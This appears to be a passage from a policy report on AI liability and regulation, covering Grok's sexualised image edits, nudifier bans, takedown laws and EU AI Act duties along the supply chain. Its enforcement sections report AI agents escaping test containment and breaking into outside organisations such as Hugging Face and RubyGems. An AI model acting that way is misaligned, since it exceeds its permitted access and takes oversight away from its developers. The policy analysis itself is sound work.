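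The same reasoning applies to harm to other people. The Hawley–Murphy bill separates reckless design from reckless deployment, and an ordinary shopper who gave a reasonable instruction would rarely count as reckless under it. A shopper who keeps sending Muse to Amazon after seeing the pop-up knows that Amazon objects, but still can't see how the agent gets in or what it copies. Meta can see these things, or could design Muse so that it can.

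## Sexual deepfakes and controls on tools, platforms and users

A sexual deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording, made or altered with AI, that shows an identifiable person naked or in a sexual act without that person's consent. Unlike a user who is asked to approve an agent's purchase, the person shown often has no chance to stop the harm beforehand, because they learn about the deepfake only after other people have seen it. Governments have tried to control this harm at every stage, so the controls can be compared fairly directly.

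Some websites and apps, known as nudifiers, are built to turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the biggest of these sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. The victims are mainly women and girls. But the largest known burst of sexualised images came from a general-purpose chatbot, Grok.

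### Grok and X

On 29 December 2025 the social network X launched a feature that used Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photos of real people on request. According to LexisNexis, a prompt such as "remove her clothes" was enough. Grok then posted the result publicly.

Two groups estimated how many sexualised images Grok made. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), The New York Times counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and judged that at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images from 11 days and found 12,995 sexualised ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that gives about 3 million.

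CCDH also estimated that 23,000 images showed children. That figure is less certain because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample, and sampling error alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. "Sexualised" also covers bikini pictures, many of which are legal. Both estimates count images, so they don't show how many people were victims. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes some of the victims, including Taylor Swift, Sweden's deputy prime minister and a child whose before-school selfie Grok had edited to put her in a bikini.

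xAI limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers to undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. It also banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes, and blocked the feature in places where it was illegal. These changes did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relates. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform.

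One company group ran the model, the editing tool and the social network. It was an unusually clear least-cost avoider because it could have trained the model to refuse, blocked the request or held back the post without identifying or persuading another company. Regulators have found the arrangement harder to deal with because their laws treat the model, the tool and the network separately.

### The regulators' response

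Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, with no provisional decision. By then Ofcom had narrowed it to whether X protected people from illegal content. The regulator can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

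Ofcom's investigation does not include xAI. In MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026), Ofcom says the Online Safety Act limits its power over images that standalone chatbots create. The Act treats an AI image posted on a social network like any other post, but Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* notes that the Act does not cover chatbots that talk only to their own user, don't search multiple websites and can't generate pornography. The British privacy regulator has opened its own investigation.

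The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. That seems right, since Grok took requests and published its answers on X.

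The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, but for other breaches, such as misleading verification badges. X is challenging that fine with the support of the US Justice Department (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A fine over Grok would probably meet the same opposition.

In the United States, victims have sued xAI and police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images. The main new laws in the three jurisdictions are at different points:

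| Law | What it controls | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Making or requesting a fake | Offences in force since February 2026 |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Making or supplying undressing tools; removal of images within 48 hours | Passed in April 2026; police guidance on tools published in October |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | Supplying undressing tools or using them professionally | Ban in effect since 2 December 2026 |
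| US Take It Down Act | Publishing fakes; removal within 48 hours | Crimes in force since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
| Minnesota's nudification law | Undressing tools | xAI sued in July 2026 to block it |

### Removing abuse images from training data

The earliest control is to keep abuse images out of the training data. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University found more than 1,000 confirmed child abuse images through links in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image models. The researchers compared the images' hashes, or short digital fingerprints, with those of images that child-protection groups had already identified. LAION, the group behind the dataset, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024. A lawsuit now accuses xAI of training Grok on such images.

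Cleaning the training data protects the children in those pictures from further use of the images, without putting lawful expression at risk. But it removes only images that someone has already identified, and a model can still combine what it learns from legal pornography with what it learns from ordinary photos of children. It protects adults even less, because a model can learn to make fake nude images of them from legal pictures alone.

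A developer can go further and remove all nudity from the training data. In 2022, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image model. Users complained that the results were worse, and the company loosened the filter within weeks. Such a filter also removes art and medical images, and people who have the weights can train the model on nudes again. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists data cleaning as one possible safeguard, alongside refusals and output filters. It makes sense to combine data cleaning with other safeguards, since a host can improve an output filter in days but may need months to retrain a model.

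### Bans on undressing tools

Britain has made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an undressing tool. According to Osborne Clarke, the offence applies to individuals and companies. It is less clear how far it covers general-purpose models. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes a tool that "can generate" fake intimate images, which would cover many ordinary image models if read literally. The law firm Lawtons describes software "to be used" for that purpose, which is much narrower. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offence, but it is not binding.

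The EU's ban deals with general-purpose systems more explicitly. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a company may not supply a system in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material.
- Such output is a foreseeable and repeatable result that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it reliably.

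The second rule could cover a chatbot like Grok. It also gives developers a way to comply without removing a general ability to draw people. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the developer releases the system, and the preamble mentions open-source releases. The law therefore seems to expect developers to correct less after release if they have published the weights and can't recall them. That is realistic, but it leaves a gap in the law for the systems that developers can control least.

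The ban is fairly carefully limited. It does not cover cartoons, pictures in which nobody is identifiable, medical uses or images made with the person's explicit consent. It also excludes partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor a sexual act, so many of Grok's bikini edits would remain legal under it. British law is somewhat broader because it also applies to images of a body covered only by underwear. A law against every degrading bikini picture would make it much harder to separate banned pictures from fashion, gossip and satire.

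Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, wants people to shun nudifiers but calls Minnesota's ban "ridiculously overbroad" and expects xAI's First Amendment challenge to be strong. A ban that excused companies with reasonable safeguards, as the EU's does, would be easier to defend, though an American court would still ask whether the First Amendment protects the images themselves.

A ban on tools should prevent images from being made, but authorities have to enforce it against websites that may be abroad. On the day the EU's ban took effect, Mantzarlis could still reach nine of the ten most-visited nudifiers from Germany and Italy, though one day is too short to judge the ban. It allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, which should deter xAI more than the operators of an anonymous website.

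Most of the sites appeared to rely on a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. The EU law's preamble calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent from the person depicted, which a box ticked by the user can't provide. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a free nude. The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, since the picture showed no real person. Using a real victim's photo would have been abusive, so Mantzarlis suggests letting authorised testers use photos donated by volunteers for testing.

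### App stores, hosts and payment firms

The companies that nudifiers depend on are easier to find than the nudifiers' owners. Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta carried adverts for the platform behind one of the sites. The European Commission says in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that app stores are often the main route to these apps. On the first day of the ban, it asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps spreading.

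An app store can remove a sexual deepfake app within hours, which stops anyone else from finding it there, but it can't remove a website. It may also have trouble recognising one advertised as a photo editor or a way to try on clothes, and a cautious store could reject legitimate apps of both kinds.

Sites that host models can act earlier in the supply chain. Civitai, where people share image models, banned models made to depict real people in May 2025, the month it lost its card processor. By July, people had uploaded thousands of these models to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. Removing a model makes it harder for casual users to find, but anyone who has already downloaded it can upload it elsewhere. At least two of the nudifiers that Mantzarlis examined sent photos to a model labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight model. Removing Qwen from hosting sites would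 affect many lawful users, and the nudifiers' copies would still work.

Payment firms can make a nudifier less profitable by refusing to serve it, even if its owner is unknown. But a user who wants one free picture may never pay, and sites can accept cryptocurrency. In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms or advertisers stop serving a platform, or to make internet providers block it. The court must find the order proportionate to the risk of significant harm. This process is fairer than a card company's private decision, which the affected business may be unable to appeal.

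Adult performers have reason to worry about pressure on these companies. After a separate British restriction on pornography, platforms removed large amounts of content and tightened their reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026). Performers feared losing income from consensual material. A payment firm earns little from any one performer and risks a scandal if it makes a mistake, so it has a strong incentive to refuse them all.

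### The 48-hour removal duty

Section 230 usually protects American platforms from liability for leaving a user's fake online. The Take It Down Act separately requires platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image, real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this requirement.

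Early enforcement has been mild. In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported. In September the FTC told victims where to complain if a platform missed the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

The duty works whichever model made the image, and the victim doesn't have to identify the person who posted it. It does nothing about images that people send by email or keep on their own devices. It also starts only when a victim finds the image. Suppose half of an image's eventual views come in the first 12 hours, half of the remainder in the next 12, and so on. If the victim complains after 24 hours and the platform takes the full 48 hours, the image has been up for 72 hours and removal prevents less than 2 per cent of the views. If the platform takes 12 hours, removal prevents 12.5 per cent. Removal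 helps more when people would otherwise keep finding the image for years.

Digital rights groups, including EFF and CDT, warned before the Take It Down Act passed that people would use it to censor lawful material. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves an image up but not if it removes one in good faith. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* asks for a signature, the image's location, a good-faith statement that it was published without consent, and contact details. These don't prove that the sender is the person in the picture. Unlike the Take It Down Act, the similar removal process in American copyright law makes senders swear under penalty of perjury that they may act for the owner, and lets the uploader contest the removal. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he intended to use the law himself because of how people treated him online.

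Supporters reply that victims previously had no effective remedy. A Texas teenager and her mother spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove fake nudes that a classmate had made, and succeeded only after Senator Cruz's office stepped in. In Britain, Hanna Basha, a lawyer who has represented a victim of image abuse, thinks even 48 hours is too long. "Why 48 hours and not 24 or even 12?" she asked in IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*. She added that many victims can't find where to report an image.

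Victims' groups do not all agree about the act. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, supported it. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image abuse, welcomed its criminal penalties but warned that people would misuse the removal process. That risk is real but narrower than critics sometimes suggest, because a platform can reject a request about an article or a clothed photo without investigating. The risk is greatest for adult performers and news reports that include nudity. Congress could reduce it by letting uploaders contest a removal and penalising knowingly false requests. The image could stay down during the dispute, so victims would not have to wait longer for its removal.

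The British duty goes further by also requiring companies to prevent people from uploading the image again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) describes a planned secure list of abusive images that platforms could check uploads against. A list of hashes, or digital fingerprints of images, can block a known image before anyone sees it on a new site, but not a new fake of the same person. An error on the list would also spread to every platform that used it.

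### Crimes of making and sharing

In Britain, the Online Safety Act of 2023 made it a crime to share or threaten to share a sexual deepfake. In 2025 Parliament passed two more offences, creating a sexual deepfake of an adult and asking someone else to create one. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* explains that the Grok controversy prompted the government to bring them into force. The American federal law covers publishing a sexual deepfake or threatening to, but not making one of an adult and keeping it private.

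The EU's ban on using undressing tools applies only to "deployers", a term the AI Act defines to exclude people acting in a purely private capacity. Whether a teenager can be prosecuted for making a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore depends on national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making such fakes and sharing them publicly.

These criminal laws hold the person who chose to cause the harm responsible, and they threaten little lawful expression beyond realistic sexual satire. They can also be enforced against someone who runs an open-weight model at home, if police can find that person. Users of hosted services are easier to find. Masnick writes that some of the Grok arrests followed reports X had sent to the American clearing house for child abuse material. After a conviction, a British court can order the offender to delete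 the images.

Prosecution is slow, however, and many offenders are anonymous, abroad or still at school. Police also can't keep up with the number of images a tool like Grok can produce. If only one in 100 of CCDH's estimated 3 million images had broken a criminal law, police would have had 30,000 images to investigate from 11 days' use of one product. In July xAI sued one of its own users over abuse images made with Grok, while facing lawsuits from victims. The user may well deserve to be sued, but xAI could have refused all 30,000 requests with a single change to its software.

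## The European Union's division of duties along the supply chain

The ban on undressing tools is one of nine bans in the EU's AI Act. For AI that remains legal, the Act gives developers, sellers and users separate duties. A revised directive on product liability will also let an injured person claim compensation from several companies at once.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk. Banned practices, such as social scoring, are at the top. Next are high-risk systems, including software that sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. A company offering a chatbot mainly has to tell people that they are talking to AI, and providers of most other systems have few duties or none. General-purpose models, which have no single use, have their own rules.

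### Who must do what

| Role in the Act | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | August 2025 |
| Provider of such a model with "systemic risk" | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | August 2025 |
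| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the training data, design for human oversight, pass a conformity assessment, monitor the system after sale | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Importer or distributor of a high-risk system | Check that the provider has done its part, and stop supplying a system that seems not to comply | Same |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, keep logs, report serious problems | Same |

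The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American states' threshold, so the Act can cover capable models that California's law does not.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments passed in July 2026 postponed the duties for two groups of AI systems. For uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring and education, the start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendments did not postpone the existing bans or the duties on general-purpose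 models.

### A hospital's triage tool

Suppose a small firm in the EU takes a large company's general-purpose model, trains it further on notes from emergency departments, and sells the result to a hospital. The tool suggests which patients a doctor should see first.

The large company is the provider of the model. It must tell the small firm what the model can and can't do, and if the model carries systemic risk, the company must also test the model and report serious incidents. The small firm is the provider of a high-risk system because it sells the tool under its own name. It will have to pass the conformity assessment and watch for problems after the sale. There is no importer unless the tool comes from outside the EU, and no distributor unless someone resells it.

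As the deployer, the hospital will have to assign trained staff to oversee the tool and suspend its use if it seems dangerous. A hospital that provides a public service must also assess the tool's effects on patients' fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that this duty starts in December 2027 and that the Commission is consulting on a standard form for it.

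The hospital would take on the provider's duties if it sold the tool under its own name, modified it substantially or gave an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, such as by using a general chatbot to rank patients. It could also take on these duties by commissioning a tool. Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, pointed out that under the draft law, when a contractor built a system for one client, the client was the provider, even if it did not fully understand the system. The final definition keeps this feature, which gives small firms a reason to call themselves contractors.

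The triage tool is high-risk both because the Act lists emergency triage and because such software is usually a medical device. Under the July amendments, the provider of a system that is high-risk on both grounds should follow the medical-device procedure for the conformity assessment. The high-risk rules start on different dates for listed uses and medical devices, so a cautious firm would plan for the earlier date.

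In December 2026, none of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The developer already has duties as a model provider, while the firm and the hospital mainly have to follow medical-device and data protection law.

Systems on the market before the start date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. According to the amendments' preamble, one lawful sale before that date exempts later copies of the same design, so a firm could sell one copy in November 2027 and go on selling that version. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. The exemption spares companies from recertifying old products, but it also discourages them from improving a tool, since a big improvement would bring it under the full rules.

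### The one-third test for modified models

The triage firm is the provider of a *system*. Whether it also becomes the provider of a general-purpose *model* depends on how far it has changed the one it started with. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative test. The company that modifies a model becomes a provider if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

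If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the firm would have to use more than 10^25 to cross the threshold. Training a model that uses 100 billion weights on 2 billion tokens of medical notes takes about 1.2 × 10^21, which is below the threshold by a factor of more than 8,000. If the firm can't find out how much compute the original took, and the original carries systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 instead, which in this case lowers it to about 3.3 × 10^24.

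Cursor would cross this threshold. If only a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, Cursor used three times as much compute for its own training as Moonshot used for the base, or nine times the limit. California's SB 53, by contrast, counts only a developer's own compute. For ordinary models, a company that crosses the EU threshold has to document only its own changes.

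*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) provides the best evidence that the test is too loose. It cites research in which most methods of improving a finished model raised its benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, typically took less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. A company could therefore make a model much more capable while using about a thirtieth of the compute that the test allows. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, even when the training data is harmless.

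The test can also be too strict. A university that gave a small model a lot of extra training in Estonian could become a provider even if the training made the model no more dangerous. This is the weaker complaint, because the university's duties would be modest.

Lowering the ratio would subject far more companies to regulation. Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI's models already had over 18,000 customer organisations in late 2023, and Williams and colleagues warn that regulating so many varied companies could be impractical and stifle innovation. They prefer to first require the original developer to limit dangerous modifications, and to regulate a company further down the chain only if it can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That works for a hosted model, because its developer can refuse a customer's training data, but for open-weight models the case for regulating the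 modifier is much stronger.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act allows regulators to fine companies but does not provide compensation for the people they harm. Compensation comes from other laws, above all the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive, and lawyers have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under it.

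Under the new directive, software counts as a product, whether people download it or use it online. The victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts will judge a product by the safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account whether it can learn after sale. A manufacturer that still controls the product through updates remains responsible for defects those updates cause and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

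Without the company's records, victims often could not prove that an AI system was defective. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. Companies can rebut all these presumptions.

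The delay to the AI Act weakens this system. A patient could use a breach of the Act's high-risk rules to help prove a defect, but those rules don't yet apply to the triage firm. Until they do, the patient would have to rely on medical-device law or one of the other presumptions.

Suppose the tool ranks a stroke patient as non-urgent, and the delay causes €600,000 of harm. The small firm is liable as the manufacturer, but can pay only €150,000. If a defect in the underlying model helped make the tool defective, the model's developer is also liable, as the maker of a component. The two are jointly liable, so the patient can collect the whole €600,000 from the developer, which must then try to recover a share from the firm. This largely solves the problem of the judgment-proof deployer. But if the defect came only from the firm's training, the developer is not liable, and the patient might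 have to sue the hospital for negligence.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a model is exempt, but a firm that builds it into a product for sale is liable for its defects. It is less clear how courts will treat a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. That seems commercial, since the free model is part of how the company makes money.

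The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not have compensated Hugging Face. Escaped agents pose another difficulty, according to Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), because a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of the product against its will. Gori asks whether it should be enough for a company to say it didn't want the escape, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent one.

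### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission made a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled some of these gaps. It covered claims based on fault, which national laws govern. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Businesses and individuals could have used it, including people whom an AI system had unfairly rejected for a job. It would also have helped claimants sue a deployer, such as the hospital, for negligence.

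The Commission announced the withdrawal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

The parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the decision to withdraw the directive in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist from Malta, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, said the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

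Kokalari is right that Europe should see how its existing laws work before adding more, especially with the new product liability directive about to take effect. But the AI Act can't replace a liability law, because it gives people who are harmed no right to compensation. The earlier liability proposal would not have fully met van Sparrentak's demand. It made fault easier to prove but left the definition of fault to national law, so a company harmed by a test might still have lost.

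The centre-right is not entirely united. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, names the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and has been able to enforce the rules on them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect. National authorities will supervise most other businesses, including the triage firm and the hospital.

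The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright as the subjects of the requests. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Uuk told Jahangir that the news service MLex had reported that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

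A further round of requests concerned agents that had broken into outside organisations during tests, including OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face in July. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since.

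The European reporting duty is considerably broader than California's, and the AI Office has already found one failure to report. Soares writes that OpenAI did not submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. By early December, the Commission had not announced any fines under the new powers.

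Requests for information are a reasonable first step for an office with so few evaluators, but the answers come from the companies under investigation. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and others ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers say about their compute use and test results. Without that capacity, the AI Office could struggle to notice a false answer.

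### Models used only inside the company

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the investigations raise the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gori replies that the Act is product legislation, based on placing a product on the market or putting it into service, and that lawyers have no clear consensus on models still in testing.

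The Act's text supports both sides. It exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that enters another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape. The preamble also says that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

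The Commission's position looks strong for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold. A provider that must assess a model's risks throughout its life can't sensibly ignore the copies it tests with the safeguards off. The Commission's position is much weaker for the research model that OpenAI never meant to release, particularly if the company ran it only in the United States. For a model that a company later releases, the strength of the position is somewhere in between, since the Commission can ask about the model's whole history once it is on the European market.

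Even if the Act applies, its strongest remedies suit products better than experiments. Ordering a company to withdraw a model from the market achieves nothing if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, quoted by Soares, points out that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators could require restrictions on internet access until the company has fixed the problem, which would be far more useful. Congress or the California legislature could impose such a rule on American laboratories more securely than Brussels can, but neither has done so.

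### One responsible company or several

Dividing duties between companies makes it easier for each to assume that another has dealt with a risk. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) proposed a simpler arrangement, in which a developer that wanted to sell its model for high-risk uses would have to give the model itself, with documentation about its training, to the company building the final product. That company could then test the model without limit and would bear full responsibility.

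This would give regulators one company to question. It would also end the awkward arrangement under hosted access, where the triage firm answers for a model that it can't inspect. But even with the weights, a small firm may not have the staff to find a flaw that the developer missed. Engler accepts that moving models around would probably make deliberate misuse slightly worse. A firm with €150,000 also can't cover a €600,000 injury, even if it is fully responsible.

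Sharing the work can also be cheaper. Suppose a thorough test of a model's general weaknesses costs its developer €1 million, and 500 companies build products on the model. If each company had to run its own test for €100,000, together they would spend €50 million and probably learn less. But the developer can't test how the triage tool performs on one hospital's patients, or whether tired nurses accept its suggestions without checking them. This fits Reed and colleagues' finding that no single party has a complete picture.

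Companies can fairly complain of duplication when two laws impose the same duty on them, as medical-device law and the AI Act may do. Under the July amendments, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which requirements companies can skip because another law already gives equal protection. This is a better way to address duplication than removing one party's duties altogether.

The gaps between the parties are harder to close. A company that turns another provider's general AI system into a high-risk one is entitled to that provider's help, unless the provider has clearly said its system is not for such use, so one sentence in the terms of service could end the duty to help. The developer of an open-weight model without systemic risk doesn't have to give the usual documentation to companies that build on it, although they may need it most. The amendments did add fines for companies that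 fail to cooperate when required.

Joint liability may do more to encourage information sharing, because a developer that might have to pay full damages for a patient's injury has a good reason to warn the triage firm about its model's weaknesses.
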